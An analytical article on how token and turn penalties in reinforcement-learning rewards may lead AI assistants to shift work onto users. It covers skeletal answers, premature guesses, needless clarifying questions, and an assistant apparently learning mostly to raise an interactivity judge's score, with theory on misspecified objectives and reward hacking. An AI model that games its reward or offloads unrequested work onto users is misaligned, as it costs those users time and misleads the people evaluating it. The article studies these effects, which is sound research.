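# Cost shifting between assistant output and user labor when only one side is charged

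## What a conversation costs and who pays

Cost shifting, in a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, means moving work or expense from one side to the other without getting rid of it. If an assistant writes half of a program and tells the user to write the rest, it has produced less text, but the other half still has to be written. Developers train assistants against a numerical score, and training on a score that counts only one side's costs may teach an assistant to shift costs to the other side. How often that happens, and whether counting both sides' costs would prevent it, are empirical questions.

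### Tokens, turns and rewards

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, takes in and produces text in small units called tokens. *Understanding and counting tokens*, an OpenAI help page, gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English or three-quarters of a word, so 75 words are roughly 100 tokens. Assistant tokens are all the tokens the assistant produces, including those the user doesn't see. Reasoning models first produce working notes, called reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output but leaves out of the displayed answer. Visible tokens are the ones shown to the user.

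Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, define a turn as one message from the user plus the assistant's response. They study reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a response, some procedure gives it a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more frequent. Each response is usually scored on its own, which Wu and colleagues argue gives an assistant little incentive to ask what the user wants. They propose scoring a response by the conversations that follow from it. Their procedure continues the conversation from a candidate response for a few more turns, scores the outcome for task success and the user's experience, and assigns the expected score to that response.

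Paying people to take part in all those continuations would cost too much, so a user simulator replaces them. The simulator is a second language model instructed to play a user with a particular goal. It makes training on whole conversations practical, but a long conversation doesn't take up any person's time, so the simulated user's labor affects training only if the reward counts it.

A developer who wants shorter responses can use a token penalty, which reduces the reward with each token the assistant writes. A developer who wants fewer interruptions can use a turn penalty, which reduces the reward with each reply the user has to give. If q is the score on the task itself, T is the number of assistant tokens and N is the number of replies the user has to give, the two rewards are q − λT and q − μN, where λ and μ are weights the developer chooses. A penalty is one-sided if it counts only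 the assistant's output or only the user's labor.

### Least collaborative effort

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people divide the work of a conversation. They seated pairs of Stanford students on opposite sides of an opaque screen and gave each student the same twelve cards. The cards showed Tangram figures, which are silhouettes made from seven geometric shapes, with no ready names. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange them the same way. Eight pairs each did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn by the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

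Under older theories, a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will let the listener pick out the right thing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs objected that this treats the speaker as working alone. In their experiment, speakers offered phrases they weren't sure of, invited corrections, and added details when the listener hesitated. They proposed instead a principle of least collaborative effort, under which both people try to minimize their combined work from the first attempt at a reference until both accept it. A speaker can choose the first phrase carefully and expect less fixing afterwards, or choose it quickly and let the listener help.

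Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons why speakers don't always take care at the start: the speaker is short of time, the ideal phrase would be too complex to take in at one go, or the speaker doesn't know enough to tell what the listener would accept. The third reason applies most directly to an assistant with an unclear request. Polishing the answer doesn't supply the missing fact, which often only the user has.

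The experiment is indirect evidence for the principle. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted words, turns and types of phrase, and inferred from the pattern that the pairs were saving joint effort; they had no separate measure of effort. The students also had good reason to economize together, since they shared a task and a careless phrase from the director took up both students' time. An assistant doesn't lose time along with the user in that way.

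*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides the effort of grounding, the process by which two people establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand, into eleven costs. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven: starting a conversation, delay, loss of precise timing, changing speakers, showing or pointing at things, making mistakes, and repairing them.

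People trade these costs against one another, and how they do so depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan cite a study by Cohen in which tutors explained to students how to assemble a pump. On the telephone, tutors first got the student to find a part and only then said what to do with it. On a keyboard, they put both instructions into one message. Typing takes more effort than talking, and changing speakers takes more effort on a keyboard than on the telephone, so people try to get more done in each turn. This makes misunderstandings more likely and repairs more work.

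"Every extra turn adds to collaborative effort," Clark and Brennan write. But they also hold that a rough utterance plus some help from the listener can take less total work than a perfect utterance. Under their theory, the goal is therefore to minimize total work rather than the number of words or turns. The theory assumes that the people trying to minimize this work feel all of it.

### The bill for a chat with an assistant

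In a conversation with an assistant, whoever runs or rents the model pays money, while the user spends time and attention. Several of the costs that Clark and Brennan describe as shared between two people fall almost entirely on the user, since a language model loses nothing by waiting.

The cost of computing the text is the easiest to estimate. OpenAI's *Pricing* gives standard rates for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens, which cost two cents. Suppose the user reads it in a minute and an hour of the user's time is worth $30. The reading then costs 50 cents, twenty-five times the price of the text. If the model also generates ten thousand hidden reasoning tokens for the same answer, they add another 50 cents to the price but nothing for the user to read. Extra turns also add a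 little. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the inputs and outputs of earlier steps carry over into each new one, although reused text can qualify for a tenth of the normal input price.

Visible assistant tokens therefore take up both the developer's computing and the user's reading time. A token penalty can save the user effort as well as saving the developer money, and Wu and colleagues defend theirs on the user's behalf, as a penalty on excess tokens "that users read and write". That defence doesn't cover hidden tokens, since the most a user gains from fewer of them is a shorter wait.

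In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) measure the cost of a session as the user's tokens plus half of the assistant's tokens. The assistant's tokens count for half because people typically read faster than they write. By this measure, travel-planning sessions with the same quality rating differed in cost by a factor of about 70. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses a good deal, including mental load, frustration and the effort of checking whether an answer is correct.

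Each reply the user has to give also requires a wait and a switch of attention. Clark and Brennan compare changing speakers by letter or email to starting the communication over. A user who has moved to another window while the assistant works is in much the same position, so even a three-word reply can take far more time and attention than the typing alone.

Repair is the user's work of noticing a misunderstanding or an error, which is the harder part, and then correcting it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observe that listeners sometimes let a doubtful phrase pass, or even feign understanding, to avoid the extra steps. Users probably do something similar when they accept a plausible program without testing it. This saves effort only temporarily, because uncorrected faults tend to lead to more.

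The remaining cost is leftover work, the part of the task that the user must still do after the conversation ends. It is not among Clark and Brennan's eleven costs, because those cover the effort of understanding and being understood. An assistant can understand a request perfectly, and make itself understood, but still leave half the program unwritten. User labor consists of reading, writing replies, repair and leftover work.

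| Cost | Who bears it | Does a penalty on assistant tokens count it? | Does a turn penalty count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the assistant's text | Whoever runs or rents the model | Yes, if hidden tokens are in the count | No |
| Reading | User | Yes, roughly, through visible tokens | No |
| Writing replies | User | No | The number of replies, not their length |
| Waiting and switching attention | User | Only the wait for text to appear | Roughly, at one flat charge per reply |
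| Repair | Mostly the user | Only the assistant's share of the text | Only when the user writes back |
| Leftover work | User | No | No |

Neither penalty counts leftover work or repairs the user makes without sending another message, so adding the two penalties together would still miss both. Joint cost accounting requires a reward that counts assistant output and user labor together, each at a stated rate.

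### One request, four replies

Suppose a user asks for a short script that removes the duplicates from a customer list stored in a spreadsheet file. "Duplicate" could reasonably mean either a row that matches another in every column or a second entry for the same customer, with the same email address but a different phone number.

The assistant could guess and write a finished script that deletes only identical rows. If the user meant that, they read one script and are done. If not, some customers still appear twice, and the user has to notice this, explain it, wait, and read a second script. Such an answer is a premature guess if the assistant lacked information it needed and asking would have been worth the extra turn.

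The assistant could instead ask, before writing the script, whether two rows with the same email address count as duplicates when the phone numbers differ. The question takes a moment to read and a few words to answer, but the user has to come back and gets no script until then.

A multi-answer covers both meanings in one reply by giving two scripts, each under a line that explains when to use it. The user doesn't have to write anything, but has about twice as much to read, half of it useless, and must choose the right script.

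Another kind of response is a skeleton script. It opens the file, steps through the rows and saves the result, but has only a comment where the user has to fill in the rule for what counts as a duplicate. This takes few assistant tokens and needs no reply, but it leaves the user the one part of the job that required a decision, and they may have asked for help because they can't write such a rule.

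The best reply depends on how likely each possible meaning of the user's message is, and on how much reading, interruptions and mistakes burden that particular user. A penalty on only the assistant's output or only the user's labor leaves out some of these factors.

Training with a token penalty that counts the assistant's words but not the user's labor will favor skeletal answers, or rounds of questions that make the user type out what a longer reply could have covered. Training with a turn penalty that counts the user's replies but not reading time or errors will favor premature guesses and long replies that offer several answers, in which the useful part is hard to find. It favors guessing because a clarifying question always requires another reply from the user, whereas a guess requires one only if it is wrong and the user comes back to complain.

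Both are claims about what training does, and either could be wrong. If q is measured by running the finished script on test files, a skeleton scores badly no matter how few tokens it took, unless a simulated user has already filled in the missing parts. Replies may be shorter only because they have less padding, and an assistant may ask fewer questions because it has become better at working out what people mean. Proving cost shifting would therefore require showing that the user has to read, write, repair or finish more, not just that tokens or turns fell.

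## Theory: how an uncharged cost changes the best reply

A token penalty and a turn penalty are both shortened versions of a formula in which every cost of the conversation has its own rate. Let v be the value of a finished task, and let S be 1 if the user ends up with what they asked for and 0 if they don't, so that the task score q is vS. The full reward is

vS − λT − ρR − ωW − μN − κL

T is the number of assistant tokens and N is the number of replies, as before. R is the number of tokens the user reads, W is the number the user writes in messages, and L is the leftover work, measured here in tokens the user has to write alone. A token penalty keeps only λ and sets the other four rates to zero, while a turn penalty keeps only μ. An early cost function for spoken dialogue systems had much the same form, and researchers have since trained an assistant using two rates of this kind.

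Suppose an assistant can give either a complete answer or one that is 450 tokens shorter and leaves those tokens for the user to write. If the user finishes the task either way, S is the same. The shorter answer saves 450λ on producing text and 450ρ on reading it, but adds 450κ of leftover work. When all three rates are above zero, the shorter answer has the higher reward only if λ + ρ is greater than κ. A token penalty sets ρ and κ to zero, so the shorter answer's reward is higher by 450λ, however long the user takes to write the missing tokens.

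The same holds for any cost with a zero rate, provided that shifting work to it reduces a charged cost and doesn't lower S. The algebra shows which reply has the higher reward, but an assistant may not learn to give that reply, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces at least occasionally.

### The four replies in numbers

This example returns to the user who wants duplicates removed from a customer list, and assumes that a full script is 600 tokens long. If the assistant guesses what "duplicate" means, it is wrong 40% of the time, and the user then writes a 40-token correction and gets a second 600-token script. If the assistant asks first, the question takes 30 tokens and the answer 20, and the script follows. Covering both meanings takes 1,200 tokens. The skeleton takes 150 tokens and leaves 450 for the user to write. The user needs 0.2 seconds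 to read a token and one second to write one (about 225 words a minute for reading and 45 for typing), and loses another 10 seconds with each reply.

| Reply | Expected assistant tokens | Expected user replies | Expected user time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 840 | 0.4 | 188 s |
| Ask first | 630 | 1 | 156 s |
| Both meanings | 1,200 | 0 | 240 s |
| Skeleton | 150 | 0 | 480 s |

With only a token penalty, the skeleton earns the highest reward, though it takes the most user time. With only a turn penalty, the skeleton and the double answer tie because neither needs a reply from the user, but the double answer earns more if the skeleton gets no credit for a script the user had to finish. If the reward counts the user's time, asking earns the highest reward.

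Guessing beats asking under a turn penalty, but it doesn't have the highest reward in any column. It can if the reward combines the two penalties. If we exclude the skeleton and penalize one user reply as much as m assistant tokens, asking has the highest reward when m is below 350, guessing when m is between 350 and 900, and the double answer when m is above 900. Guessing would also gain if the request had six plausible meanings instead of two, since an answer covering all six would be very long.

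The ranking by user time depends on how long the user takes to return to the conversation. Ten seconds per reply fits a user waiting at the screen. If returning takes more than about 63 seconds, guessing uses less of the user's time than asking, and if it takes more than 140 seconds, the double answer uses the least. A long reply with two scripts may therefore be the considerate choice for a user who checks messages once an hour. The skeleton takes the user twice as long as the double answer however long each reply takes, because typing is much slower than reading.

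### When a question pays

Whether the assistant guesses correctly or asks a question first, the user reads one full script. The question adds 36 seconds: 6 to read it, 20 to write the answer and 10 for the reply. A wrong guess adds 170 seconds: 40 to write the correction, 10 for the reply and 120 to read the second script. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, asking saves time on average when 170p > 36, or when p is above about 21%. Guessing is therefore premature when p is 40%, but it is the right decision when p is 10%, even if the guess turns out to be wrong.

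One-sided penalties move this threshold a long way. The question adds 30 assistant tokens and a wrong guess adds 600, so under a token penalty asking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 5%. Between 5% and 21%, those questions would waste the user's time. Under a penalty on replies, the question and a wrong guess each add one reply, so asking is never worthwhile unless the guess is certain to be wrong. A developer could restore the 21% threshold by combining the two penalties and penalizing each reply as much as about 123 tokens. The skeleton would still have the highest reward if it got full credit, because neither penalty counts the 450 tokens the user has to write.

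Decision theorists call the general form of this rule the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. The agent estimates how well it would do after each possible answer to a question, averages over the answers, and subtracts how well it would do by acting now. It then subtracts the cost of asking, and asks the question with the largest net value if that value is above zero. *CATWAY* (2026) studies robots that must decide whether to carry out an instruction. It proves that asking minimizes the expected cost only when the answer saves more than the question costs, assuming that the robot's probabilities are correct and that a reply resolves any ambiguity in the instruction. An assistant that puts the chance of error at 10% when it is really 40% will guess too early even if every rate in its reward is right, so premature guesses alone don't prove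 that the penalty is wrong.

People seem to weigh similar things when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models this decision with expected regret, which is how much worse someone can expect to do by acting now than by acting with all the relevant information. Expected regret depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty, whereas the 21% rule accounts for the stakes only through the 170 seconds. If a wrong script would permanently delete customer records, a much smaller chance of error would justify a question.

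An assistant may also have a third option, to look for the missing fact without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's limited attention across several tasks. Searching longer on one task leaves that person free to help with the others. In the spreadsheet example, the assistant could open the file and check whether any two rows have the same email address but different phone numbers. If none do, the two meanings give the same result, so the assistant doesn't need to ask.

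The 21% figure also depends on the user noticing every wrong guess. If they notice only half, guessing takes an expected 154 seconds of the user's time in the conversation, two seconds less than asking, and both the assistant tokens and the replies fall as well. Guessing looks better on these measures because a fifth of users leave with the wrong script. That loss can show up only in S, and only if the test compares the script with what the user meant.

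### What earns credit and when scoring stops

The skeleton can have the highest reward only if S credits the assistant for work the user did. If the test runs the assistant's own script, the skeleton fails and its reward is −150λ, which is lower than the zero for an empty reply, so no token penalty can make the skeleton the best choice. A large enough penalty would make an empty reply the best choice, but a developer would notice that quickly.

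Partial credit changes this. If the skeleton earns half the value of the task, perhaps because a grader gives points for structure, it beats asking once λ exceeds v/960. At that rate, the penalty on the 630 tokens needed to ask and then answer is about two-thirds of the task's value, which is harsh. If the skeleton earns nine-tenths of the value, it beats asking once that penalty exceeds about 13% of the task's value. If a user simulator fills in the missing rule before the test runs, the skeleton can earn full credit, and then any positive λ is enough.

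The turn penalty for guessing depends on when scoring stops. If the conversation continues until the user is satisfied, the penalty applies to an expected 0.4 replies. If scoring stops at the first answer, there is no penalty, because any complaint comes after scoring has ended. A wrong guess may still lose points, depending on the grader. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a test on ambiguous questions in which, in one variant, the assistant's answer ends the episode. The score there depends on how well the answer matches the correct one for the user's real intent, so a wrong guess adds no replies but loses points. With the numbers above, guessing would earn 0.6v on average and asking would earn v − μ, so guessing would win only if the penalty for one reply exceeded 40% of the value of the task. A grader given only the ambiguous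 request might accept either meaning. Guessing would then earn the full v and beat asking at any positive μ.

### Paying for one of several tasks

Economists have studied a version of this problem in employee pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort, only noisy measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure. The worker divides effort to maximize pay minus the personal cost of the work and an allowance for risk. In the version most relevant here, that cost depends only on total effort, so putting more effort into one task raises the cost of adding effort to the others.

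Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. Any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all the effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this kind is therefore a flat wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to follow the owner's wishes about how to divide it. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores similarly argue that, because the tests cover basic skills, teachers would have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

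The conclusion changes when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, because this strengthens the case for rewarding the measured task. Brevity can work this way, since working out which part of an answer matters makes it easier to keep the answer both short and useful. A token penalty becomes a problem when the only way to save more tokens is to leave out something the user needs.

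Parts of the contractor model don't carry over to a trained assistant. A language model doesn't find effort tiring, whether it writes 150 tokens or 600. The contractor's effort is scarce even before the bonus pulls it toward speed, whereas the assistant's tokens are scarce because of the penalty. The flat wage also has no direct counterpart, because a model can't learn from a reward that never varies. The nearest equivalent is to keep the task score and drop the token penalty, which removes the reason to write skeletons but also the pressure against padding.

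A developer has one advantage over an employer, because whoever wrote the reward can see which rates are zero. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems that exploit their scoring rules, describes the structure of the performance measure in AI as "uniquely transparent". It is harder to think of costs that the formula omits.

### Objectives that leave something out

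*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, because both lose part of what they want when they turn it into rules that someone can carry out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad this loss can get. It describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which a person would like more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. A machine then maximizes an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

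Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled yet. The step from a full script to a skeleton is a trade of this kind, with the user's spare time as the omitted attribute and computing as the resource. They call the result unsurprising and add that such a state isn't necessarily bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

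A second theorem gives the conditions under which the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also have a very low minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system in which a person cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only two of the four. Whichever two it includes, the total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. A token penalty might likewise help users while there is padding to remove and hurt them once it starts removing content.

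The first theorem fits the assistant better than the second. A user who finds the assistant useless can stop using it and write the whole script, which takes 600 seconds at one second per token. Even the skeleton saves two minutes compared with that. Being able to stop using the assistant caps the user's loss from leftover work, but not the loss from errors the user never notices.

Both theorems also concern a machine that fully optimizes its objective. Developers usually stop much earlier, and often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the harmful effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as this penalty weakens. Two teams could therefore use the same token penalty and get quite different amounts of cost shifting, depending on how far each lets its model move from its starting point.

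Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. For an assistant, this would mean rewarding a shorter reply only when it leaves the user no more work than a longer one, which requires a way to detect the extra work. The second remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

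*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) discusses the two theories together. Holmstrom and Milgrom study how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on another, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study underspecified objectives. A token penalty can raise both problems because it makes brevity compete with completeness and leaves out the user's time.

### When only one side's effort counts

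*Least effort and the origins of scaling in human language* (Ferrer i Cancho and Solé, 2003) models speakers and hearers to try to explain Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency in a text is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The model has a set of words and a set of objects, and a language is a table of which words can name which objects. The speaker's effort is low when the speaker uses a few words most of the time. The hearer's effort is low when each word leaves little doubt about the object. As *The morphospace of language networks* (Seoane and Solé, 2018) restates it, the best language minimizes w times the hearer's effort plus (1 − w) times the speaker's, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

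Seoane and Solé write of speakers and hearers that "Minimal effort for one side implies maximal cost for the other." If only the speaker's effort counts, the best language has one word for everything, and the hearer learns nothing from it. Counting only the hearer's effort gives every object its own word, and the speaker has to find the right one each time.

Counting both sides' effort doesn't by itself produce a compromise. Dickman, Moloney and Altmann (2012), in *Analysis of an information-theoretic model for communication*, solved the model exactly for equal numbers of words and objects. They scaled each side's effort to run from 0 to 1 and showed that the two always add up to at least 1. With four objects, a single word takes effort 0 from the speaker and 1 from the hearer, two words that each cover two objects take 0.5 from both, and four words take 1 from the speaker and 0 from the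 hearer. If the hearer's effort has weight w = 0.4 and the speaker's has weight 0.6, the weighted totals are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the single word is best. If w is 0.6, the order reverses and four words are best. The compromise ties for best only when w is exactly 0.5, and any other weight favors one of the two extremes.

Dickman and colleagues also found that the model doesn't explain Zipf's law. Ferrer i Cancho and Solé had reported the law at a sudden transition near w = 0.41. The transition is at w = 1/2, and languages that obey the law make up a vanishing share of the best languages there. The result about extremes doesn't depend on the claim about Zipf's law.

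There is also some doubt about which side bears which effort. Ferrer i Cancho and Díaz-Guilera point out in *The global minima of the communicative energy of natural communication systems* that frequent words are easier both to say and to recognize, so the quantity that the original model assigned to the speaker measures effort for the listener too. Visible assistant tokens also take effort on both sides, because the assistant has to generate them and the user has to read them.

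The model's main omission, when applied to an assistant, is a second turn. The speaker sends one word, and the hearer must interpret it without asking what it meant. Any work one side saves falls to the other. In a conversation, a short exchange can save work for both sides. Asking about the duplicates takes fewer assistant tokens and less user time than either guessing or covering both meanings, so it is the better choice however tokens are weighted against user time.

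The skeleton is the only remaining alternative to asking. It uses 480 fewer assistant tokens but takes 324 more seconds of the user's time, so asking is better as long as one token is worth less than about 0.7 seconds of that time. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra and $30 an hour for the user's time, the 480 tokens cost 2.4 cents and the 324 seconds cost $2.70. Asking would therefore still be cheaper if the exchange rate between tokens and time were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

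## Experiments that charge for the assistant's words

In the spreadsheet example, a token penalty favored skeletons, and questions that weren't worth the user's time, unless something else in the reward counted against them. Wu and colleagues' training method, CollabLLM, partly tests this prediction. Its reward includes a token penalty, and its assistant talks to a simulated user over several turns. But the reward also increases when the assistant is interactive, so it's hard to tell which part caused which change in behavior.

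### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu and colleagues train Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's small open model. To score each candidate reply, they simulate three continuations of up to two more turns each, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and average the scores. Their most interactive version uses online DPO (direct preference optimization), which takes pairs of the model's own replies and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other.

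The reward for one conversation is

q − min(λT, 1) + J

where q is the task score, T is the number of tokens, and J is a rating from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for interactivity. For a document, q is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the draft shares with a target article. For code it is whether the program passes its tests, and for math whether the final answer is right. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and math. The penalty can't exceed 1, so at the higher rate every token after the first 2,000 is free.

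The judge grades interactivity on three levels. The top level goes to an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions", and the bottom level to one that asks few. If the levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, moving up one level adds 0.5, which equals the penalty for 1,000 tokens in the code and math tasks and 5,000 in the document task. The penalty for a 30-token question is at most 0.015, so a question that moves the assistant up a level adds many times more than it subtracts, whether or not the user needed it.

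The simulated user's behavior also gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Its instructions are to minimize effort, begin with vague or incomplete requests, and supply details when asked, so the assistant will usually learn something by asking. In the document task, the instructions also forbid the simulated user from copying the target article into the chat, which makes it harder for the assistant to get credit for text the user wrote.

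### Whose tokens the penalty counts

Wu and colleagues say the penalty is for tokens that users "read and write", so T should include the user's messages. But the token counts in their results cover only what the assistant generated, and the appendix gives the values of λ without defining T further. The documentation for their released training code doesn't make clear what T includes either. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running CollabLLM with the open-source training library verl, lists a measure called "token_amount" without defining it. The guide gives this measure a weight of −0.0001 in a math example, while the paper's weight for math was five times as large.

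Suppose the penalty also counted the user's tokens. At the higher rate, a 20-token reply from the user would add 0.01 to the penalty, and a 600-token script from the assistant would add 0.30. With the timings from the spreadsheet example, the user takes 30 seconds to come back and write the reply, and 120 seconds to read the script. The penalty per second would then be less than a seventh as large for replying as for reading, so it would still greatly understate how much of the user's time questions take.

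### What changed after training

Wu and colleagues tested the trained assistant with simulated users on all three tasks. They compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask clarifying questions and limit how much the user has to read or type.

| Task | Assistant | Task score (%) | Assistant tokens per conversation | Interactivity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Original | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
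| | Prompted | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
| | CollabLLM | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |
| Code | Original | 9.3 | 1,590 | 22 |
| | Prompted | 11.0 | 1,510 | 34 |
| | CollabLLM | 13.0 | 1,310 | 52 |
| Math | Original | 11.0 | 3,400 | 44 |
| | Prompted | 12.5 | 2,900 | 46 |
| | CollabLLM | 16.5 | 2,370 | 60 |

CollabLLM wrote 18% to 30% fewer tokens than the original model and had higher task scores. If it had saved words mainly by leaving out parts of the task, its code and math scores should have fallen. Some gains are small, though. Of the 200 math problems, CollabLLM solved 33 and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

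The prompt alone, without any training or penalty, produced about three-fifths of the token saving on documents, half on math and a third on code. An assistant that learns early what the user wants writes fewer wrong drafts, which saves tokens even when there is no penalty for using them.

The reward formula gives a rough idea of how much the penalty mattered. In the document task, the rise in interactivity from 46 to 92 adds 0.46 to the reward, while the higher BLEU score and the 490 saved tokens add about 0.05 each. In the code task, interactivity adds 0.30 and the saved tokens add 0.14. In the math task, both averages are above 2,000 tokens, where the penalty has stopped growing, so it probably had little effect on the longer conversations. These estimates use test averages, and the conversations scored in training could be shorter, but the estimates suggest that the assistant was learning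 mostly to raise the interactivity judge's score.

The code task also shows that an assistant can remain far from the replies its reward favors, even after training. By the same estimate, the original model's conversations earn about −0.48 and CollabLLM's about zero. An assistant that wrote almost nothing would also earn about zero, since it would fail the tests, get a low interactivity score from the judge and incur no penalty. The original model could therefore have raised its reward by nearly half a point by writing almost nothing, but training made it more interactive by the judge's ratings and better at the task. One likely reason is that DPO compares replies the model already produces, and few of those are empty. The absence of skeletons after this amount of training therefore doesn't show that the reward discourages them.

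Wu and colleagues varied the reward on the document task, but none of their variants isolates the token penalty. One counts only the task score, and another adds both the penalty and the interactivity rating. Both variants score only the immediate reply, whereas CollabLLM's full reward also scores the turns that follow. The full reward led to fewer tokens per conversation than either variant, including the one with the same penalty on the immediate reply. This is consistent with the idea that penalizing a single reply encourages an assistant to move words to later turns rather than use fewer overall. But scoring later turns could equally have taught the assistant to ask better questions.

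### Questions that nobody needed

Needless questions are the clearest sign of extra user labor in these results. Wu and colleagues tested the assistant they had trained on code on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, goes home and is put to bed. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or leaving the child. Other questions have only one reasonable meaning. The test measures whether the assistant asks for clarification or answers directly, but not whether the answer is right.

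CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked for clarification needlessly on 28% of clear questions, up from about 10%.

Whether CollabLLM's extra questions would save users time depends on how often requests are ambiguous. In the spreadsheet example, a question takes 36 seconds of the user's time and a wrong guess takes 170. If an ambiguous request has two equally likely meanings, asking saves 49 seconds on average. The extra questions would then save time overall if more than about 27% of requests were ambiguous. The threshold would be higher for questions about a short story, because a wrong one-line answer takes only a moment to read and correct.

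Another experiment makes it doubtful that the token penalty caused the needless questions. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask the user questions while reasoning, without a token penalty. On Abg-CoQA, it asked for clarification on 49% of ambiguous questions and answered 71% of clear ones directly, nearly the same as CollabLLM. The two models have different origins and training, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But both were rewarded for asking questions, which is a simpler explanation of why both ask too many.

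Chen and colleagues also counted turns when they ran CollabLLM on versions of Wu and colleagues' three tasks, with a limit of five turns. CollabLLM took 3.65 turns on math, 4.82 on code and 4.28 on documents. An ordinary Qwen chat model, not trained to ask questions, took 3.85, 3.80 and 4.65. CollabLLM used more turns only on code, and even that comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues built CollabLLM on a different model.

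### Two hundred people writing documents

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid tasks, write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which. People with CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one. Conversations averaged 28 minutes, so CollabLLM saved people around three minutes compared with the original model. Of the people who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model.

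This result is good evidence against the simplest worry about CollabLLM, that its questions take people more time than they save. Time on the task includes reading, typing, waiting and at least some repair, and measuring it doesn't require a simulated user. The result is weaker evidence about the token penalty, because the original model also lacked the interactivity reward and the training on simulated conversations.

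Several features of the study favored an assistant that asks questions. Participants had instructions to answer its questions thoughtfully and to share their prepared notes gradually instead of pasting them all in at once. Someone writing a real personal statement might well paste everything into the first message, which would make many of the questions unnecessary.

Everyone also had to complete at least eight exchanges. A person who was satisfied after five had to keep going, so the study couldn't show whether CollabLLM would have let people stop sooner. Wu and colleagues don't report how far each group went past the minimum, so the time saved may have come from quicker exchanges, fewer exchanges beyond the eighth, or both.

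The ratings left out the work of merging text. Participants were instructed not to hold it against the assistant, because merging wasn't its responsibility. But if an assistant writes an introduction in one turn and an ending in another, someone still has to put them together. One participant praised CollabLLM for helping them focus on "one part of the story at a time", which may be a pleasant way to write but can leave the document in pieces. The recorded time would include the merging only if participants did it before finishing the session.

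In the written comments, one participant complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given. A user of the prompted model similarly complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Since no penalty shaped the prompted model, a small language model losing track of earlier turns is at least as plausible a cause as the penalty on words.

### Fewer questions and less hidden reasoning

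*Reasoning While Asking* is easy to mistake for a test of a token penalty, because its reward has an "efficiency" term and its model writes far fewer tokens after training. The efficiency term actually counts clarification turns. A correct answer earns a base score, plus a bonus of up to the same amount. The bonus multiplies a judge's rating of how helpful the questions were by

(M − n) / (M − 1)

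where n is the number of clarification turns and M is the maximum allowed. With a limit of five, one question leaves the bonus whole, two reduce it to three-quarters, and five remove it.

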